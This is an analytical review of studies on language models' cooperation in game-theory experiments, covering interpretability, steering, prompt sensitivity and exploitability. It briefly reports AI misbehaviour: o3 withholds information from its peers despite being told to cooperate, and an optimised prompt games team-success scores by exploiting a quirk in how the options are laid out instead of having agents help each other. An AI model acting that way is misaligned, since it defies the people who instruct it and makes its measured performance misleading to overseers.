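A language model passes text through layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers. After the last layer, the model converts this list into probabilities for the next word. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion after each earlier layer, which gives a rough picture of what the model would write next if it skipped the remaining layers.

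Lekeas and Stamatopoulos applied the logit lens to Llama 8B, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. They compared only the probabilities of Cooperate and Defect, rescaled to add up to 100%. They averaged the results over fifty prompts with an invented history in which both players had always defected.

Defect was ahead through layer 23. Cooperate then rose to 95% at layer 30, before the last layer reduced it to 39%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the late rise a cooperative override and the final drop a correction. When they renamed the actions Circle and Square, the late rise disappeared, so the names did affect the network's activity. In all their prompts with neutral names, the last layer gave 85–93% to whichever action filled the history, so the model mostly favored repeating past moves.

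They found a late rise to 97% in both Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, followed by smaller corrections. They argue that the size of the correction matches how much each model cooperates when it reasons step by step, but their behavioral results contradict this.

| Model | Cooperate after the last layer | Distance when reasoning | Approximate cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 82% | 0.00 | 0% |
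| Qwen 72B | 59% | 0.29 | 15% |
| Llama 8B | 39% | 0.04 | 2% |

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat Llama 70B's 0.00 as full cooperation, but on their scale it means mutual defection. The model with the highest probability for Cooperate cooperated least. The readings fit the one-word answers better, since the two larger models cooperated in those answers and Llama 8B did not. But a random ranking of the three models would still put Llama 8B last one time in three.

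Llama 8B's own results also cast doubt on whether the correction explains its defection. Under the first four prompts in the Circle and Square experiment, the final probability of Cooperate stayed between 36% and 39%, while the model's actual cooperation rate ranged from 2% to 100%.

Part of the problem may be that the logit lens prompts asked the model to reason before choosing, so the next word would normally begin the reasoning rather than name an action. In the examples that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos print, Llama 8B continued with "Please respond with your answer," so they were comparing the probabilities of two words that the model was not about to write.

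### Steering the choice

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested whether some part of the internal activity causes the choice by changing that activity directly. They first calculated the average difference in layer 22 activity between two contrasting sets of prompts. This difference is a direction, a pattern of activity that they could strengthen or weaken in two ways. Steering adds a multiple of the direction at three layers, at every word of the prompt. Clamping sets the amount of the pattern to a fixed value in one layer, only at the last position.

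Steering in one direction lowered the probability of Cooperate from 39% to less than 1%, and steering in the other raised it to 97%, though strong steering made the model's text incoherent. With clamping, the probability rose at every one of twenty settings, from 0% to 92.5%, and the text stayed fluent. These figures are again probabilities for the next word, not moves in a game.

As a check, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos recalculated the direction from three new sets of prompts. The new directions were almost identical to one another but had almost nothing in common with the original. Clamping the new directions at the highest setting gave probabilities of only 8%, 51% and 21%. Repeating the procedure therefore does not recover the original direction, although that direction has a strong effect.

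They also tried three random directions and report only erratic effects with inconsistent signs. But the sign of a random direction is arbitrary, and two of the three had large effects. Moving from the lowest to the highest clamp setting lowered the probability of Cooperate from 79% to 11% for one and from 86% to 4% for the other. The original direction has a somewhat wider range, but a large enough change in an arbitrary direction can evidently also turn Cooperate from likely to unlikely. This weakens the case that the original direction is a specific mechanism for cooperation.

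Steering along the same direction also changed the model's choices in the stag hunt, where hunting a stag together pays each player 4, hunting a hare pays 3 whatever the other player does, and hunting a stag alone pays nothing. Stag is the cooperative choice, but steering that favored Cooperate in the dilemma moved the model towards Hare. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos cite this as evidence that the direction does more than encode the word Defect. It is also evidence that the direction doesn't represent a general willingness to cooperate.

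### The lean before post-training

In the base version of Llama 8B, the probability of Cooperate passed 60% by layer 13, reached about 99% at layers 27 and 28, and did not fall back at the end. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest that this lean toward cooperation comes from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing, but they did not test this interpretation.

This is better evidence that the models imitate what people write than that they imitate how people play. People cooperate much less than 99% of the time in most versions of the game, and experienced players rarely cooperate in the last round. A bias toward the word "Cooperate" would also explain why cooperation fell when the actions were renamed Circle and Square.

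The base-model result is less secure than the others because Lekeas and Stamatopoulos obtained it with an earlier set of prompts. When they switched to the newer prompts and corrected an error in their calculation, Llama 70B's final probability rose from 45% to 82%. They also measured only the base model's word probabilities and did not have it play the game.

Word order is another possible cause, since Cooperate always came before Defect in the prompt. In the random games examined with the logit lens, the pattern across layers depended on whether Circle or Square came first, not on the payoffs. A base model might favor Cooperate because it came first, or because it is a more common word than Defect. Swapping the two words would test whether order matters.

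### Changing generosity in other games

Two other studies give better evidence that models have internal representations of generosity that affect their choices in several games. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5 7B from its answers to moral dilemmas, such as ones about charity and helping coworkers. They strengthened this direction while the model played six games. In the dictator game, where a player decides how much of $100 to give away, the average gift rose from $15 to $55. The model also cooperated more often in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

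Weakening altruism had smaller and less predictable effects, and strong negative steering even increased some offers. Sun and Zhang also found that when they strengthened a forgiveness direction, the model wrote about rebuilding trust but sent less money to a partner who had betrayed it.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to Llama 3.1 8B. A sparse autoencoder separates a network's mixed activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. By comparing prompts that described the player as generous or selfish, they identified 2,048 features, about 0.02% of the total.

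Zhang and colleagues then ran the generous prompt but gave one group of 328 features the values they had under the selfish prompt. Giving in the dictator game fell by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when they did the same with 328 features chosen at random from the rest. They also built a steering direction from the features and used it without any description of the player. In a trust game, the direction raised the average investment from 16.4% of the model's money to 43.2%, and reversing it lowered the average to 2.8%. The direction hardly changed the model's answers to three reasoning puzzles, so it was not just making every number larger or smaller.

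These results make it more plausible that a network can contain a prosocial disposition. But neither study tested a repeated game with an announced last round, and a direction that can make a model generous may not be what makes it cooperate normally. A more direct test would weaken the altruism features in round ten, after nine rounds of mutual cooperation. If the model then defected but still answered questions about the payoffs correctly, a prosocial disposition would explain its usual cooperation better than failed reasoning would.

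Sun and Zhang's method could also help identify the kind of disposition involved. They built a separate direction for how altruistic the model expects others to be, and found that it changed the model's predictions about its partner more than the altruism direction did. With the standard payoffs, lowering that expectation in the last round should make a reciprocator defect but not change the choice of a simple altruist that was willing to cooperate with a cooperator.

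## Whether cooperation survives higher stakes, longer histories and real tasks

Even if a network represents generosity, the model's cooperation may still depend on details of the prompt, such as its language or how much history it includes. Some changes in behavior are sensible, since a selfish player should defect more readily when the payoff for defecting is higher, and a reciprocator should cooperate less after seeing more defection. But neither has a reason to play differently when the rules are translated into French.

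### Showing more of the past

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds. They used a prompt to tell the models that there was a 99% chance of another round, and that they should aim for long-term rewards and reason before choosing. The prompt also included between 0 and 80 past rounds. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent, first with 2 past rounds visible and then with 80.

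| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |
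| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |

Liu and colleagues find a "memory curse" in 18 of the 28 model-game combinations, but only two of those are in the prisoner's dilemma. With ten past rounds visible, about as many as in the ten-round games, five of the seven models still always cooperated in the dilemma, though GPT-OSS 20B's cooperation rate had already dropped to 23%.

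Cooperation can fall in this way even if the player's disposition doesn't change. Suppose a player defects whenever the history it can see contains a defection by its partner. If the partner defects once and then cooperates, the player will defect for two rounds if it sees only the last two rounds, and for eighty if it sees the last eighty.

In one test of the cause, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds of the trust game in the prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so prompt length was not the main problem. A model that reciprocates cooperation would respond this way, but so would one that copies whatever fills its context.

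They also paired a player that saw 2 rounds with one that saw 80 in the same game. Llama 4 Scout cooperated 28 percentage points less with the longer history. This is good evidence that the visible history itself affects the choice.

The role of reasoning is less clear. Models that answer directly can be rigid, either in cooperating or in refusing to. With 80 rounds visible in the trust game, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated when it answered directly but cooperated only 7% of the time when it reasoned first, though this is the game in which reasoning reduced its cooperation most. In the public goods game, Gemma 3 12B earned exactly what a group earns when nobody contributes when it answered directly, and it earned more when it reasoned.

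Finally, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose to at least 96% in all four games. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, so the model may mainly have learned to cooperate. Much of the effect didn't depend on a long history. With only two rounds visible, cooperation also rose by 25 to 54 points in every game except the dilemma, where it was already 97%.

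Gemma 3 12B's behavior in the dilemma is hard to explain as a response to its partner. The model cooperated in 3% of rounds when the prompt never showed any history, but in every round when the prompt was set to show at least one past round. It cooperated even in the first round, when there was no history to show. Unless the games started with an invented history, some other difference in the prompt must have mattered.

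### Multiplying the payoffs

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* tests GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas whose length is announced. The payoffs are penalties. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets 10. The researchers multiply all the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10.

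The multiplier should not affect a selfish player or a simple altruist. A reciprocator should cooperate less as the stakes rise, because betraying a cooperator saves 0.2, 2 or 20 points depending on the multiplier. Chakraborty's students behaved roughly this way.

All three models instead cooperated more at stakes multipliers of 1 and 10 than at 0.1, though Mistral Large changed very little. A classifier trained on simulated games labeled 39% of players as constant defectors at the lowest stakes and 18% at the highest. None of the motives economists have proposed for last-round cooperation predicts more cooperation at higher stakes.

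The researchers compare the result with a simulated population in which successful strategies spread. In the simulation, constant defection reaches about 97% at the highest stakes, because larger payoff differences make selection stronger. The researchers attribute the models' different behavior to alignment training and human training data. However, they gave half the players a cooperative personality and the other half a selfish one. The 29% of players that always cooperated and the 26% that always defected may have just been following these descriptions, without any influence from ordinary post-training.

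Models may also have mistaken the penalties for points. Cooperation would then look dominant, since it would seem to earn 10 instead of 6 against a defector and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. The prompts said that lower penalties were better, which should have made this mistake less common.

The same researchers gave three small open models 30-round games with payoffs multiplied by 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation was generally highest at multipliers of 1 and 10, then stopped rising or fell. The models seem to have been reacting to particular numbers rather than to the stakes, perhaps because amounts like 2 and 20 are more common in descriptions of games than 0.02 or 2,000. If higher stakes had made the models more careful of their partners, cooperation should have kept rising.

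Raising the temptation to defect is a different test because it changes the relative payoffs. Affonso used four versions of the dilemma in which mutual cooperation always pays 3 but exploiting a cooperator pays 4, 5, 6 or 7. At 7, two players who take turns exploiting each other each average 3.5 points per round, more than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. Less cooperation in that version could therefore benefit both players. Affonso's main results combine the four versions with other games, so the published averages don't show how the models responded to greater temptation.

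### Another language or another character

In the payoff-scaling experiments, the share of constant defectors among the three commercial models ranged from 22% with English prompts to 30% with Arabic ones. Among the small open models, it ranged from 10% with Vietnamese prompts to 34% with Arabic ones. Arabic prompts produced the highest share in both groups, but Vietnamese prompts ranked in the middle among the commercial models.

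The researchers suggest that languages carry cultural associations from the training data. A model might also understand the rules less well in some languages, which a comprehension test in each language could reveal. Either way, the payoffs are the same in every language, so the models' sensitivity to language is arbitrary and counts against their having a stable disposition.

An assigned character is closer to an instruction, so a model that changes its play to fit the character may be doing what the user wants. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 20 Portuguese characters, including a trusting psychology student and a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit. Each played 15 rounds of a dilemma with the standard payoffs against GPT-4.1 mini, and the players talked before every choice.

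Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently, and analytical ones exploited their partners most. But only two characters were analytical, and one was a gambler, so the analytical result may reflect those two descriptions more than an analytical personality. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 3B cooperated in every round of most sessions, whatever character they had.

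Leon and colleagues did not test the models without characters, so they can compare characters with each other but cannot measure how far any character moved a model from its usual play. The conversations could also have affected the results, because the Ministral model often announced its choice at the end of its message, giving its partner information that players in an ordinary dilemma do not have.

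### From one version to the next

Affonso reports that cooperation in OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases, while in Google's it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The OpenAI comparison starts with a "mini" model and ends with a "nano" model, a smaller and cheaper class, and the table separates the classes.

| Model line | Cooperation rate in successive versions |
|---|---|
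| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

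Cooperation fell within each class of OpenAI's small models, but part of the headline drop comes from comparing models of different classes. Affonso warns that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently", but 33 is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell to about an eighth of its earlier rate, and defection less than doubled, from roughly 50% to 94%.

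The larger models do not follow either trend. The rates for OpenAI's models fell and then mostly recovered, and Google's fell between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models played only scripted opponents, so their rates can be compared with one another but not with those of the mini, nano and Flash models, which also played other language models.

Opponents' reactions can exaggerate a small difference in cooperation between model versions, because a player that defects early meets more defection later. The first round avoids this problem, since no opponent has moved yet. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 63%. The two models have slightly different numbers of usable games, so a different mix of games could account for some of the gap.

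The rise in cooperation across Google's models also depends on the experiment. In the games of de Melo and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated between 43% and 57% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 52%, a change of at most nine points. A trend across versions under one prompt may therefore not hold under another.

Average cooperation rates can also hide changes in the last round. Claude Sonnet's average barely changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6, but its last-round cooperation rose from 32% to 59%. Gemini Pro's average fell by 20 points, while its last-round cooperation stayed at zero. Testing whether a new version will still cooperate in the last round therefore requires measuring that round separately.

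### When helping costs nothing

Small games leave out most of what AI agents do at work, such as finding information and passing it on. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a simple version of such work. Ten instances of a model start with different pieces of information, and each has two tasks that require four pieces. Over 20 rounds, they can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks. Sending is free, and the sender keeps a copy. The prompt tells every instance to maximize the group's total revenue and to cooperate.

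A simple program that always asks, shares and submits completes about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of that number, and the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. But capability and performance were almost unrelated across the eight models, although the paper's title suggests that more capable models do worse.

The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to test whether models were unable to do the work or unwilling to share information. When a program answered all requests, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could ask for information and complete tasks. When the program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%. In that condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% and Claude Sonnet 4 91%.

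The evidence of withholding is weaker for o3-mini. It answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary version, but its output fell from 50% to 17% of the maximum when the program made the requests. The program may have changed o3-mini's behavior, for example by sending it far more requests than its copies had.

Sending information neither helps nor hurts the sender in this task, so o3's withholding does not look like simple selfishness. In its private notes, o3 wrote about information as something to trade, and in one it called a piece "a great bargaining chip". If every player waits for the others to share first, nobody gets what they need, just as two players who defect first and then copy each other never start cooperating. When the researchers paid a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece sent, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half the maximum.

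Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which cooperated in the announced last round of Pal and colleagues' games, also shared most readily here. GPT-5 Mini, which rarely cooperated in Affonso's games, answered only 45% of requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less consistent across the studies. It cooperated in just 28.5% of its choices in Affonso's games but reached 86% of the maximum when it mainly had to answer requests. This difference is reasonable because sharing didn't reduce its own payoff, whereas cooperating in a dilemma did.

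### When one agent pays and another benefits

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), agents must also give up reward to help each other. Economists speak of moral hazard in teams when a worker bears the burden of an effort that others cannot see but shares the benefit with them. In the game, two agents each choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can earn a sure reward of 0.35 from its own work, or give that up and pay a fee *k* to learn the other agent's unsafe option and post a warning.

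One version uses a scripted partner, so the team always succeeds if the agent pays. Success is worth 1 point in total, and the agent receives a share *α* of it. The agent gives up 0.35 points plus a fee *k* when it pays, so paying benefits it only if *α* is greater than 0.35 + *k*. With a fee of 0.10 and a share of 40%, the agent gives up 0.45 points to receive 0.40, although the two agents together gain a net 0.55.

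GPT-5.6 Sol followed this boundary closely. It always paid when it would gain 0.05 points overall and never paid when it would lose 0.05. Fable 5, the predecessor of the Claude Fable 5.1 that Perrault and Wilder tested, paid in 97.9% of the cases where it would lose points. Fable 5 answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation.

Malenfant also finds that Claude Opus 4.8 switched close to the boundary. However, it paid in 15% of cases when the loss was 0.05 but in 46% of all losing cases, so it must have paid more often at some larger losses. An altruist would do the reverse, paying less often as the loss grew, because a larger fee gives the partner no extra benefit.

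In the full game, two copies of the same model cooperate by paying a fee *k*, warning each other and using the warnings. Each gets 0.65 − *k* if both do this, and 0.35 if neither pays. An agent that keeps to its own work while its partner pays gets 0.50. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *k* is between 0.15 and 0.30.

Here the ranking of the two models reversed, and GPT-5.6 Sol helped more. It helped 99% of the time at a fee of 0.15 and 70% at 0.30, then almost stopped at 0.40, much as a player who wants the highest joint score would. Fable 5 helped 56% of the time when there was no fee and only 6% at 0.15. It may have doubted that its help would work, since success now depended on another agent, and its teams never succeeded at any fee. Whatever the reason, a company that had seen only one of these versions would have wrongly predicted which model helps more in the other.

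Good team results do not prove that agents helped each other. Malenfant used a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt to raise its score. With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, while paying for information fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new prompt relied on the most attractive option always being the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed that pattern, success dropped to 12.5% in one version and to zero in another.

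### What "robust" should mean

If a model cooperates because it cares about its partner's points or about returning a favor, it should make the same choice across languages, action names and layouts. We can fairly expect the same choice across stakes only for some motives, because a model that returns favors may reasonably betray its partner once the gain is large enough.

A company that replaces one model with another cares whether the two behave consistently, but a difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 does not mean that either model's behavior is unstable. A model's cooperation rate can also change across settings for good reasons, such as having to give up more to cooperate or having a less reliable partner. The model should respond to those reasons in the same way in each setting.

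Researchers could test whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a preference for cooperating by studying its choices in the last round with a generous partner. They could translate the prompt, shuffle the action names and multiply the payoffs by anything from 0.01 to 1,000, then separately raise the gain from defecting. If cooperation survived the changes in language and names and fell only as the gain grew, it would look like a preference that a large enough gain can outweigh. If cooperation also changed with the language or the names, its average rate would mostly reflect the researchers' choice of prompts.

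## What cooperative models lose to partners that defect

A model with a stable preference for cooperating can lose points to partners that defect. The number it loses depends mainly on what it does after a defection, and much less on whether it cooperates in the last round.

### Ten rounds in points

The table shows total points over ten rounds with the standard payoffs, the model's first and the partner's second. In the first column, the partner defects only in the tenth round.

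| Model's strategy | Partner defects in round 10 | Partner defects from round 6 | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 27, 32 | 15, 40 | 0, 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 27, 32 | 19, 24 | 9, 14 |
| Tit-for-tat, but defect in round 10 | 28, 28 | 19, 24 | 9, 14 |

A tit-for-tat player whose partner defects only in the last of ten rounds scores 27 points, compared with the 10 that two constant defectors each earn. Defecting in round ten as well would have earned it only one more point. Over ten rounds, it scores at least 9 points whatever its partner does, and it never finishes more than 5 points behind, however long the game lasts. This is because a partner that has defected against its cooperation can do so again only after cooperating while tit-for-tat defects, which lets tit-for-tat regain the 5 points.

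An unconditional cooperator has no such protection and loses 5 points to its partner each time the partner defects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated to the end with generous partners but usually defected against extortionate ones, so its risk is closer to the second row than the first.

### Five models against a constant defector

Pal and colleagues asked five models what they would do after each possible result of the previous round, so they could treat each model's answers as a complete strategy. Claude Sonnet 4's answers match a rule called Forgiver, which cooperates in the first round and defects only after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected. GPT-4o's answers amount to grim trigger. GPT-5's rule is close to Claude's, but it cooperates only about half the time after defecting against a partner that cooperated.

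Forgiver does badly against a partner that always defects. In round one it cooperates and gets nothing, while the defector gets 5. In round two it retaliates by defecting, and both get 1. Because both defected, Forgiver cooperates again in round three, and the cycle repeats. After ten rounds Forgiver has 5 points and the defector has 30.

Pal and colleagues also asked the models what they would do given the results of the last two rounds. The table shows the expected points, based on each set of answers, for ten rounds against a partner that always defects. The model's points come first, and all figures are rounded.

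| Model | Sees one past round | Sees two past rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5, 30 | 6, 26 |
| GPT-5 | 5, 30 | 6, 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5, 29 | 3, 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7, 23 | 9, 14 |
| GPT-4o | 9, 14 | 9, 14 |

The defector's payoffs alternate between 5 and 1, averaging 3, so it earns the same 30 points it would have earned by cooperating with Claude's rule throughout. The rule therefore gives a partner no reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat does, because constant defection against it earns 14 points instead of 30.

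A partner who knows Claude's rule can get 32 points either by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, or by cooperating once and then defecting nine times. Claude gets 27 points under the first plan and 7 under the second, but a selfish partner has no reason to prefer the first.

Defecting can become the better plan when the game may end after any round, because the defector gets the 5 points first and the game may end before the rounds worth 1. Pal and colleagues tested Claude's rule against a million randomly chosen strategies. When the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, 2% of the strategies earned more against the rule than the rule earns against its own copy. That share rose to half at a 20% chance and to all of them at 50%. Claude Sonnet 4 did not change its answers as the chance of ending rose.

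Seeing a second round helps Claude Sonnet 4 a little. With it, the model waits for two rounds of mutual defection before it tries cooperating again, which leaves a constant defector 4 points worse off than a cooperator. Llama 3.3 70B becomes easier to exploit, because it stops cooperating only after its partner has defected on it twice in a row and cooperates again after one round of mutual defection.

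### Why a forgiving rule can still win

Pal and colleagues then calculated how the five rules would score against each other and against copies of themselves. They did this for 15 versions of the experiment, which differed in payoffs, chance of ending and wording, and report that Claude Sonnet 4's rule won 12 of the 15 tournaments. But in their supplementary tables, another model's rule scored higher than Claude's in at least five of the tournaments, and Claude's came last in one of those.

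Many of the margins are also tiny. In the tournament based on the original prompt, each rule's total was the sum of its average points per round in five pairings, and a rule that always achieved mutual cooperation would have scored 15. GPT-5's rule scored 14.9793 and Claude's scored 14.9792.

The scores are close because no constant defector took part. In the original experiment, all five rules usually open with cooperation, and none of them breaks off mutual cooperation. Only Gemini's sometimes opens by defecting. After such a start, Claude's forgiving rule soon cooperates again, and Gemini's does the same often enough that Claude's averages 2.98 points per round against it. GPT-4o's grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a defection and averages 2.85.

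The same habit loses points when the partner is less willing to cooperate. With a 50% chance of the game ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with defection in more than half of its trials and almost never cooperated after mutual defection. Claude's rule averaged 1.46 points per round against Gemini's, which averaged 3.39. In that tournament, Claude's rule came last and Gemini's came first.

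Another set of tournaments did include defectors, because adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro defect constantly or almost constantly. Against GPT-5's rule, which kept returning to cooperation, they scored 2.74 points per round and GPT-5's rule scored 0.56. Against Llama's grim trigger, they scored only 1.04 and Llama's rule scored 0.99. Llama's rule won the tournaments, and GPT-5's came second only because it earned 3 points per round against its own copy. Without that pairing, GPT-5's rule drops to last and Llama's still wins.

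These figures are all calculated from answers to single questions. In an actual ten-round game, the model sees the whole history and may stop cooperating with a partner that has defected eight times in a row. Something similar happened in Affonso's games with newer models, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated only about 4% of the time after its opponent had defected. At that rate, a constant defector would get about 15.5 points over ten rounds and the model would get 8.6, which is nearly the same as tit-for-tat's result. The model and the prompt were both different, so the longer history may not be the reason for the low cooperation rate.

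### Partners that exploit only part of the time

Constant defection is easy to recognize, but an extortionate strategy is harder to spot because it mixes cooperation with defection. It fixes the relationship between the two players' long-run scores so that the extortioner always gets the larger share of whatever they gain over mutual defection.

Suppose an extortioner keeps its own gain at three times the model's, with the standard payoffs. If the model always cooperates and the extortioner cooperates in a share *q* of the rounds, the model averages 3*q* points and the extortioner 5 − 2*q*. Mutual defection pays 1, so the extortioner needs

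5 − 2*q* − 1 = 3(3*q* − 1)

which gives a *q* of 7/11. The model then averages about 1.9 points per round and the extortioner about 3.7. The split is very unequal, but 1.9 is still better than 1. A player who cared only about its own points, and knew that the partner would never change, would give in.

The three newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners but in only 17.7% with extortionate ones. They probably gave up some points by mostly refusing to cooperate with extortioners, but they also kept the extortioners from earning much. Refusing could earn the models more later if the partner learns, since an extortioner that earns little has a reason to offer better terms. The experiment couldn't test this because its scripted partners never adapted.

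The older models in the same study seem to have cooperated with extortionate partners slightly more often. De Melo and colleagues report a rate of 33.4%, but they give the same figure for partners with bad reputations, so one of the two is probably a misprint. Their other averages suggest that the rate with extortionate partners was in the twenties.

### One defecting model in a pair

Two language models can also lose most of the benefits of cooperation without either exploiting the other much. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired their four open models with each other for fifty rounds of the named prisoner's dilemma, in which the models gave one-word answers. Llama 70B, Qwen 32B and Qwen 72B cooperated with each other in every round. When any of them played Llama 8B, which nearly always defects in this version of the game, cooperation broke down.

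The average distance from mutual defection in those pairings was between 0.07 and 0.09, which means that neither player cooperated in more than about three of the fifty rounds. The larger model therefore scored at most about 3 points less than the 50 it would have earned from constant mutual defection, but about 100 less than the 150 it earned with a cooperative partner. Llama 8B gained little from defecting, since it can't have scored much more than 60.

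Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested only pairs of models, so their experiment doesn't show that defection is contagious, as they describe it, or that one defecting model can end cooperation in a mixed population, as they warn. Llama 70B kept cooperating with the two Qwen models in its other games. For defection to spread, a model would have to treat a third player worse after meeting Llama 8B, and no model carried memories from one partner to the next. When the models reasoned step by step, both the collapse and the steady cooperation became less reliable.

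### When higher scores decide who survives

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, studied populations of players. Each of their main tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every player played all the others, then strategies with higher average scores got more copies in the next phase and the others got fewer. Payne and Alloui-Cros squared each strategy's relative score to speed this up, so a strategy that scored 20% above average grew by about 44%, before rounding.

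The payoffs were standard. The match had a fixed probability of ending after each round. The prompt stated this probability and the goal of maximizing the total score. The table shows the two more advanced models, each of which started with two copies.

| Chance of ending after each round | GPT-4o mini: cooperation | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperation | GPT-4o mini: copies in phase 5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash: copies in phase 5 |
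|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.6% | 85.2% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 87.1% | 76.8% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 95.7% | 2.2% | 0 | 16 |

When the game has a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, another round is likely enough for tit-for-tat and grim trigger to sustain cooperation, and cooperating did not hurt GPT-4o mini. The tournament with a 75% chance is the most like an announced final round. Another round follows only a quarter of the time, and even grim trigger needs a chance of at least one half to sustain cooperation. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating in that tournament and had disappeared by the third phase.

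The model's cooperation rate was highest in the tournament where cooperating made the least sense. The average match there lasted about 1.3 rounds, so about three quarters of all moves were opening moves, and the model had few chances to retaliate. The high rate therefore doesn't mean that the model responded to the risk by becoming more generous.

Payne and Alloui-Cros note that the two models' average scores in this tournament were close, at 2.21 points per move for Gemini and 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. The comparison makes GPT-4o mini look better than it was, because its average covers only the first two phases, when many players still cooperated. Gemini's average also includes the later phases, when nearly everyone defected and most moves earned 1 point. Each tournament ran only once, so a change of one or two copies could be luck, but 16 of 24 places is unlikely to be.

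In a final tournament with a 10% chance of ending, three language models started with four copies each, alongside one adaptive program and one that moved at random. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini both cooperated about 96% of the time, but Claude ended with five copies and GPT-4o mini with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated 92.5% of the time, ended with six. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe Claude as the quickest of the three to restore cooperation after a defection, whoever had defected. As in Pal and colleagues' tournaments, forgiveness did well where most partners would cooperate. All of these models are now old, so the results are better evidence of which habits survive than of how current models play.

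### Knowing which model is on the other side

De Melo and colleagues point out that a partner who knows which model it is playing could time its defection accordingly. In their twenty-round game, a partner who cooperates with Claude Sonnet 4.6 for nineteen rounds and then defects would end with 102 points and the model with 97, instead of 100 each. Defecting earlier doesn't help against a model that retaliates, because a partner who defects from round nineteen gets 7 points and then 3, the same total as for two rounds of cooperation.

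A cooperative model risks more if the last round is worth more than the others. Suppose the tenth round of a standard game is worth ten times as many points. A partner who defects in that round gets 50 points instead of 30, and the model gets 0 instead of 30. In an ordinary round, the model would lose only 3 points. A business faces the same risk from a customer who pays promptly for several small orders and then takes a large one without paying. None of the ten- and twenty-round experiments raised the stakes at the end, so they don't show whether models that cooperate in the last round would become more careful.

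A partner that planned to defect would need different tricks for different models. Gemini 3 gave weight to a reputation based on a questionnaire, which a dishonest partner could fill in to look cooperative. The partner would not need to do this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, because generous play was enough.

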